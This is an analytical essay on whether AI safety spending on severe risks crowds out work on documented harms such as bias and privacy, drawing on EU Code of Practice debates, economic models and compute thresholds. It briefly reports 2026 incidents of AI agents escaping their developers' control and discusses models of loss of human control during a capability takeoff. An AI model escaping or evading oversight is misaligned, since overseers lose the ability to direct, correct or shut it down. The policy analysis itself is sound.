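# Opportunity Costs of AI Safety Spending: Speculative Risks, Concrete Harms and Small Developers

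## The argument and what it assumes

Some critics of AI safety rules argue from opportunity cost. They say a developer has limited money, staff time and computing power for safety, so the more it uses to guard against severe but poorly evidenced dangers, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, the less it has for harms that people already suffer. These include biased employment decisions, leaks of personal data and sexual images made without consent. The critics often add that small companies and open-source projects lose the most because they have the least to spend. The argument appeared in an unusually explicit form in Brussels at the end of 2024, while experts were drafting a European code of practice for general-purpose AI models.

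The EU's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, among other things puts extra safety duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name. The Code of Practice is a voluntary document that providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act's rules on general-purpose models (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

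### Two objections to a list

The first draft of the Code, published on 14 November 2024, listed "systemic risks" that providers of the most capable models would have to assess and reduce. These are large-scale risks specific to those models. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Releases First Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), a law firm's summary, gives the six types in this order: cyber offences; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control of models; automated use of models for AI research; large-scale persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination.

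CDT Europe, the Brussels arm of the Center for Democracy & Technology, which works on human rights in technology policy, objected in its comments on the draft to both the contents and the order of the list. It saw no clear evidence that current or imminent models posed a significant marginal risk (danger beyond what existing tools and information already create) in cyber offence or mass-casualty weapons. Without such evidence, it wrote, spending heavily on those risks at the expense of more concrete ones "would be a poor allocation of providers' limited capacities". It was more tentative about loss of control, but considered the idea still fuzzy and asked whether work on it would drain resources from better evidenced risks, above all at small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs, which EU law defines as firms with fewer than 250 staff and limited turnover or assets) and at "lesser-capitalised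 collaborative open source AI projects".

The claim about weapons depends on a judgement about marginal risk. CDT Europe cited two surveys from 2024 for that judgement, one by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues and one by a US government agency, so the claim describes the models of that year. CDT Europe gave no budget figures and named no provider that had cut its work on bias or privacy to make room for weapons testing. It inferred the diversion from how the Code would work. The drafters had said that the list of risks was not exhaustive, but CDT Europe reasoned that providers would naturally put the listed risks first and would have to do so.

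Its remedy was to change the list. Discrimination should lose the qualifiers "large-scale" and "illegal" and cover any decision with legal or similarly significant effects on a person, a test that CDT Europe took from EU data protection law. One reason was that a scale requirement might lead providers to neglect discrimination against small minorities. It wanted child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery on the list, along with invasions of privacy and mass surveillance. Finally, the drafters should arrange the risks from least to most speculative, or else state plainly that the order meant nothing. (They went the other way: by March 2025, as CDT objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), they had left discrimination and privacy off the main list on the ground that other laws dealt with them better.)

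Together, these requests would have made the list longer. CDT Europe wanted some of the severe risks defined more narrowly, chiefly to protect free expression, but did not ask the drafters to remove any. A provider with a fixed budget would have less to spend on each risk on a longer list, unless the ranking determined where the effort went. The argument therefore depends mainly on the proposal to re-order the list.

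In *EU AI Act*, published on 12 December 2024, Hugging Face reached a similar conclusion, partly for a different reason. The company runs a widely used platform for sharing models and datasets, and many of its users are small developers, so it speaks for them and also has a commercial interest in their costs. Like CDT Europe, it expected that measures against better grounded risks would go "under-resourced" if providers put significant effort into the others. It also gave a reason unrelated to how budgets are divided. Small and medium developers rely on open or collaborative solutions, such as a published test or filter that a five-person team can run. These solutions work only once researchers roughly agree on what the risk is and how to measure it. Where researchers disagree, each developer has to construct its own scenario and tests, which a large company can afford but a small one often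 cannot.

Hugging Face went through the draft's six types of risk to show how far off agreement was. It called loss of control a speculative notion without a clear definition or threat model (an account of who or what would cause the harm, and how). It said that persuasion depended too much on context to evaluate in the model alone, and that automated AI research was at best a factor in other risks. It found cyber offence and discrimination better grounded, but doubted that either could be tied to measurable properties of a model outside a particular use. The two critics disagreed about discrimination. CDT Europe wanted a broader entry for it in the code, which was addressed to model makers, while Hugging Face thought that much of the harm came from how people deploy models.

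Hugging Face therefore proposed that independent third parties, perhaps coordinated by the scientific panel of the EU's AI Office, research risks and remedies, rather than proposing a better list of duties for each developer. Developers would supply timely information about their models and adapt the findings to their own products. This would avoid duplicated effort and lower everyone's costs. Hugging Face also sketched a new classification with three categories: inappropriate use of AI in critical settings, information security problems that come with scale, and abuse that AI makes much cheaper to carry out.

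The two remedies follow from the two mechanisms. CDT Europe would change what a developer does first with its existing resources. Hugging Face would relieve the developer of much of the work, which could help a small provider even if severe risks remained the top priority.

### Opportunity cost, speculative risk, documented harm

Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative use of the same resources. Suppose a small company has one engineer with forty weeks a year for safety, and testing a model for help with biological weapons takes fifteen of them. The opportunity cost of the testing is whatever the best other use of those fifteen weeks would have achieved. That use might have been an audit of how the model ranks job applicants, or it might have been a new product feature, in which case the company gave up no safety benefit by testing. Crowding out is the narrower case in which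 an increase in one kind of safety work reduces another.

The other two terms describe evidence. A documented harm is one that somebody has recorded in use. "Speculative risk" is the critics' loaded label for a severe risk whose likelihood people infer more from tests, models or argument than from recorded harm. The OECD draws a similar line in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, which calls actual harms "AI incidents" and potential dangers "AI hazards". The AI Act instead includes both in its definition of systemic risk, which the European Commission publishes as part of *Article 3*. That definition covers "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A provider therefore cannot meet the duty by addressing only recorded harms or only potential ones.

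Most risks lie somewhere between documented and speculative, as the critics' own examples show. AI-generated abuse images are at the documented end, since child protection organisations had found them in circulation by 2024. The harms in the bias studies that CDT Europe cited are slightly less well documented. Those studies show language models giving prejudiced answers about speakers of a dialect, repeating race-based ideas in medicine, and favouring some groups in mock hiring tasks. These tests are good evidence, but none of them records a particular person losing a job. Hugging Face's leading example of a neglected risk is more speculative. It is a global outage like the one that the security company CrowdStrike caused in 2024, but caused by faulty AI-written code. The 2024 outage was real, while the AI version was an inference from a neighbouring field, and Hugging Face presented it as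 one. Loss of control was near the speculative end in 2024, since the case for it rested mainly on argument.

A risk's place on this scale also doesn't directly measure its probability. Calling a risk speculative means there is little evidence about how likely it is, so it could still be likely. CDT Europe carefully called the likelihoods "unclear", but people repeating the argument can easily take "speculative" to mean "improbable". A laboratory finding or a real incident can also move a risk a long way along the scale within months, so a ranking from late 2024 needs checking against what has happened since.

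A fair comparison would apply the marginal risk test to both speculative risks and concrete harms, but critics also tend to apply it only to the speculative risks. CDT Europe asked how much a model adds to the danger from weapons beyond what other technologies already contribute. It did not ask how much a biased model adds to discrimination in hiring, where human recruiters have prejudices of their own. The model may well add a great deal, since it can repeat the same bias across thousands of employers.

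### Five premises

The critics' conclusion, that effort on speculative risks costs more than it is worth and costs small developers most, depends on five separate claims:

1. A developer's budget for safety is limited.
2. Rules, or the norms of the field, steer that budget towards speculative risks.
3. Work on documented harms falls as a result.
4. The same resources would have prevented more harm there.
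5. Small developers and open-source projects bear the heaviest loss.

Each of these can be false while the others are true, and what is left of the argument then differs from case to case.

The critics' argument assumes that a developer's safety budget does not grow when the developer faces a new duty. This is a stronger assumption than a finite budget. If the duty costs *D*, the developer adds *B* to its safety budget in response, and *S* of the new spending also protects against documented harms, then work on documented harms falls by *D* − *B* − *S*, or not at all if that number is zero or less. For example, if the duty costs 4, the developer adds 2, and 1 of the 4 also protects against documented harms, that work falls by 1. If the developer instead finds the whole 4 by postponing a product launch, that work does not fall, however scarce money is.

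Hugging Face itself weakened the steering claim by suggesting that the draft listed these risks because several large developers already had safety frameworks built around them. If so, those companies had already chosen to focus on these risks, and the Code would have changed little there. A critic who wants to reverse that focus would need to do more than change the rules. The draft would have shifted effort mainly at providers that had not made the same choice.

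Documented harms might also keep their share because work on the two kinds of harm overlaps, which is the *S* in the sum above. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that social and catastrophic harms often have the same causes. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text its developers trained it on, and filtering that text can address both. They recommend that AI companies stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. The size of the overlap depends on the measure, however. A filter for training data may serve both purposes, but a specialist's review of virology answers does not help a job applicant.

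Even where crowding out occurs, it is a mistake only if the lost work would have done more good, which is a judgement about value as well as fact. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, so one way to compare the two kinds of work is by how much another week on each would lower that combination. The overall size of a problem does not settle this. Another week is poorly spent on a vast problem if it would achieve nothing, or on a well-documented one if the provider has already done most of what it can.

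CDT Europe and Hugging Face make different claims about small developers. CDT Europe argues that fixed costs, which do not grow with a developer's size, take a larger share of a small budget. Hugging Face argues that shared tools are missing, which would hold even for a small firm that never cut any other safety work. Both claims assume that the rules apply to small firms. CSIS noted in *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* that the drafters assumed, in the first draft, that only a small number of providers would have models with systemic risk, the class for which the Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations) in training. The drafters also stressed proportionality to company size and simpler compliance for SMEs. If the duties cover few small developers, the argument might still hold for large companies and lose only its claim about small ones.

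CDT Europe had a separate complaint about open-source projects. The draft asked for security measures around a model's unreleased parameters, and CDT Europe doubted that these were useful for a project that planned to release its parameters anyway. It also objected that the draft would require providers to restrict how people use their models, when most open-source licences impose no such restriction. This complaint is separate from the previous one because such rules can be wasteful even if every risk on the list is real and no other safety work suffers.

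### The opposing view

Those who give priority to severe risks can answer that work on these risks is underfunded and that the critics are wrong about what it competes with. A harm that could kill millions may deserve more effort than it gets even if it is unlikely. A catastrophe that has not happened leaves no record of incidents, so anyone who ranks risks by recorded harm will put it last, however close it is. A company that builds AI models uses its engineers and chips mainly to make the models more capable and sell them, so a month of testing a model for weapons risks is more likely to delay a launch than to cancel a privacy audit. On this account, people who work on bias and people who work on biosecurity both compete with the product side for resources, and setting them against each other helps neither.

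Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose ranking safety work by how much harm it can be expected to reduce, with no automatic preference for preventing catastrophes. Both camps could accept this rule in principle. They consider the worry that work on catastrophic risks would then lose out, and reply that it would keep its place if it reduced enough expected harm. They say they suspect it would not rank above other safety work, but they do no calculation.

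Both halves of the opposing view may also fail to apply to a small project. Severe risks might be underfunded across the whole field, but working on them could still be the wrong use of a three-person project's spare month if its model is too weak to add to those risks. Safety work plausibly competes with product development at a company with revenue and a launch calendar, but a volunteer project may have no product work to cut. Its maintainers would then have to take the time for a new testing duty from bug reports, documentation or a better filter for abusive images.

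## How a limited safety budget is divided

A developer with a fixed amount of time for safety prevents the most harm when the last month spent on each kind of work prevents the same amount of harm. If one more month on documented harms would prevent more than the last month on speculative risks, the developer should shift time from speculative risks to documented harms until the last month on each prevents the same amount. This rule assumes diminishing returns, which is usually realistic. For example, the first audit of a hiring tool finds the worst faults, so a fifth finds much less.

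### Ten months of staff time

Suppose a company has ten staff-months a year for safety. It spends *x* months on documented harms and *y* months on speculative risks, and the harm it prevents, in some common unit, is 3√*x* + √*y*. The square roots represent diminishing returns, since quadrupling the months spent on either category only doubles the harm prevented. The 3 favours the critics' position because it means the same number of months prevents three times as much harm when spent on documented harms as on speculative risks.

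An extra month prevents roughly 3/(2√*x*) on documented harms and 1/(2√*y*) on speculative risks. These are equal when *x* is nine times *y*, so the company does best with nine months and one, and prevents 9 + 1 = 10. Even with a weight of 3 the best split leaves something for speculative risks, because the first weeks on a neglected problem are worth a lot. (That is partly a product of the square root. If a biosecurity test were useless until someone had put three months into it, the company might do better to skip it.)

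Now suppose a rule requires a company to spend at least four months on speculative risks. The table shows the result for a company with a fixed budget, one that can expand its budget, and one whose two kinds of work overlap.

| Situation | Documented harms (months) | Speculative risks (months) | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten months, free choice | 9 | 1 | 10.00 |
| Ten months, with the rule | 6 | 4 | 9.35 |
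| Budget grows to thirteen, with the rule | 9 | 4 | 11.00 |
| Ten months with overlap, free choice | 6.4 | 3.6 | 10.49 |
| Ten months with overlap and the rule | 6 | 4 | 10.49 |

With a fixed budget, the critics are right that work on documented harms falls, by a third, and that total harm prevented falls too. But the total falls by only 6.5 percent, because the three months taken from that work were the least productive of the nine, and the work they went to also prevents some harm. A large shift of staff is therefore weak evidence of a large drop in harm prevented.

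If the company hires to meet the rule, it keeps all its existing safety work and prevents more harm than before. The best split of thirteen months, with 11.7 on documented harms and 1.3 on speculative risks, would have prevented 11.4, but that matters only if the company would have added the three months without the rule. Hiring for only part of the duty can also restore the total. About 1.1 extra months bring it back to 10, although work on documented harms would still have dropped from nine months to about seven.

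The last two rows assume that each month spent on speculative risks also does half a month's work on documented harms. The company would then choose to spend about 3.6 months on speculative risks even without the rule, so the rule would barely reduce the harm it prevents. If the company had overlooked the overlap and kept nine months on documented harms and one on speculative risks, the harm prevented would be 10.25, and the rule would increase it.

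The weights matter at least as much as the budget. If concrete harms get a weight of 2 instead of 3, the best split is eight months on them and two on speculative risks, and the rule lowers the total by about 2 percent. Below a weight of roughly 1.2, the company would spend at least four months on speculative risks anyway. Someone who thinks the critics have the weights backwards would put the 3 on speculative risks. With those weights, the total is 6 when the company spends nine months on concrete harms and one on speculative risks, and the rule raises it to 8.45. This person and the critics disagree about whether moving the three months is a mistake because they disagree about the weights, and nothing in the budget shows which weights are right.

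In the same example, a four-month minimum that applies regardless of company size hurts small developers most. A company with forty staff-months would choose to spend four on speculative risks anyway, so the rule doesn't affect it. With five staff-months, a company's total falls from 7.07 to 5, a loss of 29 percent, and a company with only four has no time left for documented harms. These figures illustrate CDT Europe's point about small providers, provided the rule requires as much of them as of large ones.

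### Substitutes, complements and spillover

Economists call two tasks substitutes when more effort on one makes further effort on the other harder. Testing for weapons risks and auditing for bias are substitutes if the same engineer does both and gets tired. Tasks are complements when effort on one makes the other easier. For example, an engineer who builds a system for running thousands of test prompts against a model can reuse it for a bias audit, though somebody still has to write the audit and interpret the results. Spillover, as in the table, goes further because work on one risk also completes part of the work needed on another. Real safety measures differ widely in how much they spill over.

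Critics tend to assume that spending on one kind of safety work comes entirely at the expense of another, while people who want to merge safety teams tend to assume that work on one kind helps the other. A developer will usually see both effects. For example, a rule that funds a shared testing system could lower the cost of work on bias in the same year that it takes up the time of the person who would have done that work.

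### Effort follows what is measured

The invented company wants to prevent as much harm as it can. A real one also responds to fines, contracts and reputation, and these depend on what outsiders can see. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied this problem for employers and workers. Their leading example was a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

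In the model, a worker divides effort among several tasks and finds that effort burdensome. The employer cannot observe effort directly. It sees imperfect signals of effort on some tasks and none on others, and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus tied to the signals. The bonus therefore makes the worker try harder and also directs the worker's attention towards the tasks that earn it.

Suppose the employer can measure task 1 but not task 2. The best bonus on task 1 is then proportional to

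*B*₁ − *B*₂ × (*C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂),

where *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values to the employer of slightly more effort on each task. The fraction comes from the worker's costs and gives the amount of effort on task 2 that the worker drops for each extra unit on task 1. If the tasks are substitutes, the fraction is positive and the best bonus shrinks. If they are complements, it is negative, and the employer should pay a larger bonus because the unmeasured task benefits too. Where the lost work is worth more than the work gained, the whole expression falls below zero, and the employer does better with no bonus even if it can measure task 1 perfectly.

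Holmstrom and Milgrom then consider an extreme case, in which the worker's burden depends only on total effort, not on how it is divided between tasks. A homeowner hires a builder and can measure whether the job finishes on time, but not the care that goes into it. A bonus for speed leads the builder to put no effort into care. If a job without care is worthless, the homeowner should pay a flat fee. This works only because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume the builder is willing to do some work without a bonus.

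CDT Europe's complaint about the EU code fits the same multitask model. The regulator is the employer, the provider is the worker, and the reward is a recognised way of showing compliance with the AI Act. CDT Europe (2024) expected providers to put the listed risks first, as the multitask model predicts when the same staff handle listed and unlisted risks. The third draft, of March 2025, widened the difference in reward by placing discrimination and privacy on a list of optional risks. CDT attributed this choice to a narrow reading of the Act, under which a systemic risk must arise from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Bias does not fit that reading easily, because weaker models are biased too.

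The optional list also limited what outsiders would see. Civil society groups warned in a joint letter (CDT, 2025) that independent assessors would look only at the risks a provider had itself identified. Providers could also argue that they needn't tell companies building on their models about optional risks they had not selected. A provider that neglected bias would then lose no reward, and there would be little evidence of the neglect for anyone to act on.

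The multitask model does not fit perfectly, however, because providers have reasons outside the code to work on bias and privacy. These include data protection law, discrimination law and customers who will not buy a product that embarrasses them. The drafters relied on such laws when they left the two risks out of the main list. In the model's terms, such a provider is like the builder who does decent work on a flat fee. How much bias and privacy work the provider keeps doing under a new duty depends on how far that work and the new work require the same people.

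In the school example, the neglected skills are the ones that are hard to test, but several of the risks listed in the EU draft were themselves hard to measure. A developer can already run a published test for bias in mock hiring decisions, whereas in 2024 researchers did not agree on what a test for loss of control should contain. When developers must address a risk that nobody can measure well, they are rewarded for whatever an assessor can see, such as long documents and high scores on whichever test exists. Effort spent that way would be wasted even in the view of someone who ranks loss of control above everything else, and reordering the list would not fix the problem.

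In the model, adding discrimination to the list restores the balance only if assessors can judge that work about as well as the rest. Another remedy is to split the jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer with two workers should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the remainder, so that a strong reward for the first worker doesn't pull the second away from work that nobody can score. Hugging Face's proposal to hand research on risks to independent bodies has some of this effect. Within a company, though, splitting the jobs conflicts with Harding and Kirk-Giannini's proposal to put "ethics" and "safety" staff in one team. A merged team can make better use of spillover, while a separate team with its own budget protects work that earns no credit under the rules. Which is better probably depends on how much the work overlaps, and separate teams help only if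 managers leave their budgets alone.

The evidence that Holmstrom and Milgrom cite for their theory comes from sales forces and fast-food chains. Electronics firms, for instance, tended to employ their own salespeople rather than independent agents on commission where individual sales were hard to measure. This supports the general mechanism, but it does not show how strongly an AI developer would react to a list of risks.

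### Taking the resources from somewhere else

Neither the invented company nor the multitask model shows where a larger safety budget would come from. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, examines this question for computing power in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). Gan models a single leading AI company that divides a growing stock of chips among research to make models more capable, research to make them safer, and service to customers. The company starts with 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers, so any extra percentage point for safety has to come from one of the other two.

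The model covers an imagined "takeoff" period of 18 months, in which AI goes from automating the work of programmers to outperforming top experts. The danger is a permanent loss of human control, which grows more likely as models become more capable. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger by the same proportion, so early knowledge is worth more. A regulator tries to minimize the total danger over the period within two limits. Customers may lose no more than a set share of the service they would have received during the takeoff (11.5 percent in the main case), and no stage of capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

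If the company takes chips for safety research from customers, they get less service in the meantime, but capability advances on schedule. Taking the chips from capability research slows progress, which gives safety researchers longer to learn before each new level of capability arrives but also keeps the company at each dangerous level for longer. In Gan's main comparison, the extra learning time outweighs the longer exposure to danger, and a unit of safety research reduces danger by 25 percent more when its chips come from capability research than when they come from customers.

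Taking computing power for safety from capability research can still reduce service to customers more than taking it from customers directly. Slowing the research delays both better models and the release of its chips to customers when it finishes. The better source therefore depends on how useful those chips would be to customers. If customers could use all of them at once, each unit of lost service reduces cumulative danger by 0.084 when the computing power comes from customers and by 0.062 when it comes from research, so taking it from customers is better. If customers could use none of them, the figure for research rises to 0.111, and research should contribute too. The result changes at the point where customers would receive 63.5 percent of all computing power after the takeoff period.

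In the baseline, the safety share is constant throughout, and customers can fund an increase from 5 to almost 15 percent. If more of the safety work is done early, Gan calculates that customer funding alone lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent in a milder scenario. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The results show what follows from accepting that example's judgements and are not forecasts.

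The choice of source depends on the starting shares, which Gan assumed. If capability research begins with more than about 64 percent of the chips, taking some away delays it less, and it becomes the better source even if customers could use everything it frees. Gan notes that, according to the 2026 accounts of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. The baseline answer may therefore be wrong for one of the companies it is meant to describe. A larger allowance for lost service also shifts the burden towards capability research, because each further cut hurts customers more once they have little left.

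Several other assumptions simplify the problem. The regulator can see how the company uses its chips and can enforce the shares, the company has no aims of its own, and competition is represented only by the 12-month deadline. Danger is also assumed to end with the takeoff period, though relaxing that assumption barely changes the 63.5 percent threshold. The productivity of safety research matters much more. At a tenth of the assumed productivity, slowing capability research does more harm by prolonging exposure than good by allowing extra learning, and taking chips from customers reduces danger more than slowing capability research does.

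The model does not distinguish between kinds of safety work, which is its most important feature for the dispute over crowding out. It has one safety share, one stock of knowledge and one harm, loss of control. A company could follow Gan's baseline advice and triple its safety computing by taking computing from customers, and then either leave its work on bias unchanged or reassign its bias specialists to the new research. The model does not represent that choice. It therefore gives the critics' opponents a coherent account of how safety can draw on products and capability research, but no evidence that companies behave that way.

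Computing power is also only one of the scarce inputs. Auditing a hiring tool, for example, requires people who understand recruitment and employment law. Gan's answer is also of little use to a volunteer project, which can't draw on customers' chips.

### When a duty on one firm lets another save

Safety spending can also move between companies. One company often builds a general model and another adapts it for medicine, law or finance, so the product's safety depends on both. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) models this arrangement as a game. The general developer invests first and the adapter builds on the result. They share the revenue, which rises with the quality of the finished product, and each pays for its own investment. A regulator may set a minimum level of safety for either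 firm or both.

The preprint of Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) has a simple version of the model in which safety is the only quality that matters. Revenue equals the product's final safety level, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the two firms split the revenue equally and there is no rule, each adds 0.25, which brings the product's safety to 0.5 and gives each firm a profit of 0.1875.

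Now the regulator requires the adapter to sell nothing with a safety level below 0.49, slightly less than the market was already delivering. The general developer can stop investing in safety, and the adapter must then supply the whole 0.49 if it wants to sell. The adapter's safety spending almost quadruples, from 0.0625 to 0.24, and its profit falls to about 0.005, which is still enough for it to keep selling. The general developer's profit rises to 0.245, and the product is slightly less safe than it was with no rule.

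A stricter rule on both firms works much better in the same example. If the general developer must bring safety to 0.5 and the adapter must raise it to 1, safety doubles and each firm's profit rises to 0.25. Both firms would like this arrangement, but without a rule to enforce it, neither could trust the other to keep to it. Once the general developer had invested, the adapter would earn more by adding only 0.25.

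The upstream half of the rule also protects the adapter. The game's formulas imply that a minimum of 1 for the adapter alone would produce an equally safe product, but the general developer would stop at about 0.29 and the adapter would make no profit. This gives some support to critics who worry about small firms, since the company that adapts a model will often be the smaller of the two. But the game doesn't specify the firms' sizes, and the adapter could be a hospital group or a large bank.

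The journal version adds a second quality, performance, and allows safety work to raise or lower the cost of performance. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this general form, some weak rule on the adapter backfires in every game where both firms would have invested in both qualities without a rule. A rule never backfires if it covers only the general developer, or if it sets a minimum above the safety level the market would have reached on its own. In their simulations, a narrow range of rules backfired, with a modest loss of safety, while a wider range left both firms better off.

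This is a kind of crowding out between firms rather than between risks. The model combines all harms into one measure of safety, so it cannot show whether work on weapons displaces work on bias. It is more relevant to which firms regulators should place a duty on. If regulators set weak rules for deployers alone, model developers could cut back on work such as filtering training data and leave deployers to repair the result at greater cost. That is a reason for caution about regulating only deployers, even if, as Hugging Face thought, much discrimination arises from the way people deploy models.

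Whether model developers would do this depends partly on competition. Laufer and colleagues suggest that rivalry between general developers could reduce the effect, since adapters would favour a model that needed less repair, but they leave that case to later work. They had no data on AI rules to test the game, and they present its results as possibilities, not as advice on any particular law. Their real-world parallel is Amazon, which set strict terms for its delivery contractors and, after fatal crashes, argued that the contractor was responsible. The parallel makes the incentive plausible, but it doesn't show how far an AI developer would cut its safety work.

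## Which small developers and open-source projects the rules reach

Rules can push a small developer towards speculative risks by requiring it to work on them, or by changing what it gets from larger companies, such as models to build on and test results to reuse. In the EU, the duty to assess severe risks generally starts at 10^25 FLOP of training compute, and most small open projects train their models with far less. In the US, the heaviest duties also depend on a developer's revenue or spending. Neither system makes a typical small developer test for weapons risks. Exceptions would mostly be in the EU, where a company that crosses the compute threshold gets no exemption for being small.

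### From six risks to four

The first draft of the Code of Practice listed six types of systemic risk. The third draft, published in March 2025, required providers of systemic-risk models to assess only four: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It made assessing the risk of discrimination optional.

In its comments of 13 March 2025, Hugging Face accepted one of the four remaining risks, cyber offence, as concrete and measurable, and expected collaboration to make testing affordable for small developers. It called the other three an "impossible challenge" for open developers. On biological risk, it quoted a recent study that found no immediate danger from the language models of the time. On manipulation, it complained that the draft let developers define "harmful" and "manipulation" themselves, although their commercial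 interests might conflict with public health. It considered loss of control, as the draft defined it, closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard. That judgement predates the incidents of 2026 in which AI agents escaped their developers' control. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* mentions those incidents as a reason for the new interest in legislation.

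The objection concerns testing as well as how likely these risks are. Hugging Face had already argued that small developers need shared tests, which depend on scientific agreement about a risk. It now added that without such agreement no developer can prove that it has been diligent, although well-resourced companies could get by with results that loosely matched the wording of the risk. As a compromise, Hugging Face suggested that the drafters move the three risks to the optional list, at least until a review two years later, while large developers with particular concerns could continue the research.

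The drafters did not adopt this. The final Code, published on 10 July 2025, keeps all four risks, and providers that sign its safety chapter must assess each one for their systemic-risk models. But it defines the disputed terms more precisely. Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. Loss of control means humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

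Providers have to assess and reduce the risk of discrimination only if they find that it is systemic. They must always assess four fixed risks, including weapons, and look for others through a structured process that covers every kind of harm in the Act's definition of systemic risk. The Code gives non-discrimination and privacy as examples. But each provider decides for itself whether discrimination is a systemic risk, and it could argue for leaving bias out by reading the definition narrowly, as CDT thought the third draft did.

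The critics are therefore right that the Code steers effort towards the risks they consider speculative, but their case about small developers is weaker. The drafters said the systemic-risk class should contain only "5-15 companies". Hugging Face disagreed, because it saw more and more small teams reach state-of-the-art performance by building on open models and concentrating on one stage of development. It also noted that in the third draft the drafters mostly promised requirements proportionate to the risk and wrote little about the size of the developer.

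### What each developer owes in the EU

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. Many small developers train models above that threshold. A model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) passes it after training on about 2.4 trillion tokens (word fragments).

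Open-source models are exempt from the documentation and information duties. To qualify, the developer must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, and must publish its parameters and information about its architecture and use. The guidelines exclude licences that allow only research or non-commercial use. An open-source developer still needs the copyright policy and the training summary.

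Providers of systemic-risk models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft, and test it, including by attacking it as a hostile user would. An open-source model loses its exemption if it is a systemic-risk model.

| Model | Documentation for authorities and downstream companies | Copyright policy and training summary | Systemic-risk duties |
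|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose, proprietary | Yes | Yes | No |
| General-purpose, open-source | No | Yes | No |
| Systemic-risk, proprietary or open-source | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP are presumed to pose systemic risk, but a provider can try to persuade the Commission that its model does not. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users. A small laboratory that built a very capable model with less compute could therefore have systemic-risk duties. This partly supports Hugging Face's point about small teams, though the duties would apply only if the Commission designated the laboratory's model.

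The Act's preamble also calls for simplified ways for SMEs to comply without excessive cost. In the Code's safety chapter, this mostly means that a small provider may ask the EU's AI Office for support and resources. A ten-person company with a systemic-risk model would still have to assess the same four risks as Google.

The model rules require most small open projects to do work on copyright and training data, but not on weapons risks. Hugging Face wanted the Code to give this work more weight. It wrote that transparency and copyright were immediate issues that affected most models, and that the third draft had "severely deprioritized" them. It also found that the copyright provisions burdened small developers. The second draft had contained explicit copyright exemptions for SMEs, but the third left it unclear when such exemptions applied. A project that releases a model for open-ended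 use in many countries also has trouble writing a single copyright policy for it.

A developer who adapts someone else's model rarely becomes the provider of the modified model, because the guidelines set the threshold at one third of the original model's training compute. If an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters took 10^25 FLOP to train, a start-up would have to use more than 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to modify it, enough to train a model of that size on about 8 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning it on one billion tokens takes about 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly one eight-thousandth of the threshold. If a start-up did pass the threshold, its duties would cover only the modification.

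### Who crosses 10^25 FLOP

A standard approximation gives the training compute of a language model:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

For each token, training takes about two operations per active parameter to make the prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to correct the error. Only active parameters count because many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token. A model with 49 billion active parameters therefore crosses 10^25 FLOP at about 34 trillion tokens, however many parameters it has in total.

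The table applies the formula to three openly released models, using their developers' reported figures. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, makes OLMo and publishes its data, code and parameters. Apertus comes from two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre. DeepSeek is a Chinese company whose V3 model competed with the best proprietary models when it came out at the end of 2024.

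| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B | 32 billion | 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% |
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 63% |

All three fall below the threshold. The formula may underestimate the computing that counts under the law, because the guidelines also include some other computing that goes into a model, such as generating synthetic training data. The difference would hardly matter for OLMo, but it could matter for a successor to Apertus, since a model of the same size would cross the threshold if trained on about 24 trillion tokens.

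DeepSeek-V3 supports Hugging Face's case by showing that a developer can approach the leading companies with a third of the threshold's computing power. But it also weakens that case, because a team that efficient stays under the threshold unless the Commission designates its model.

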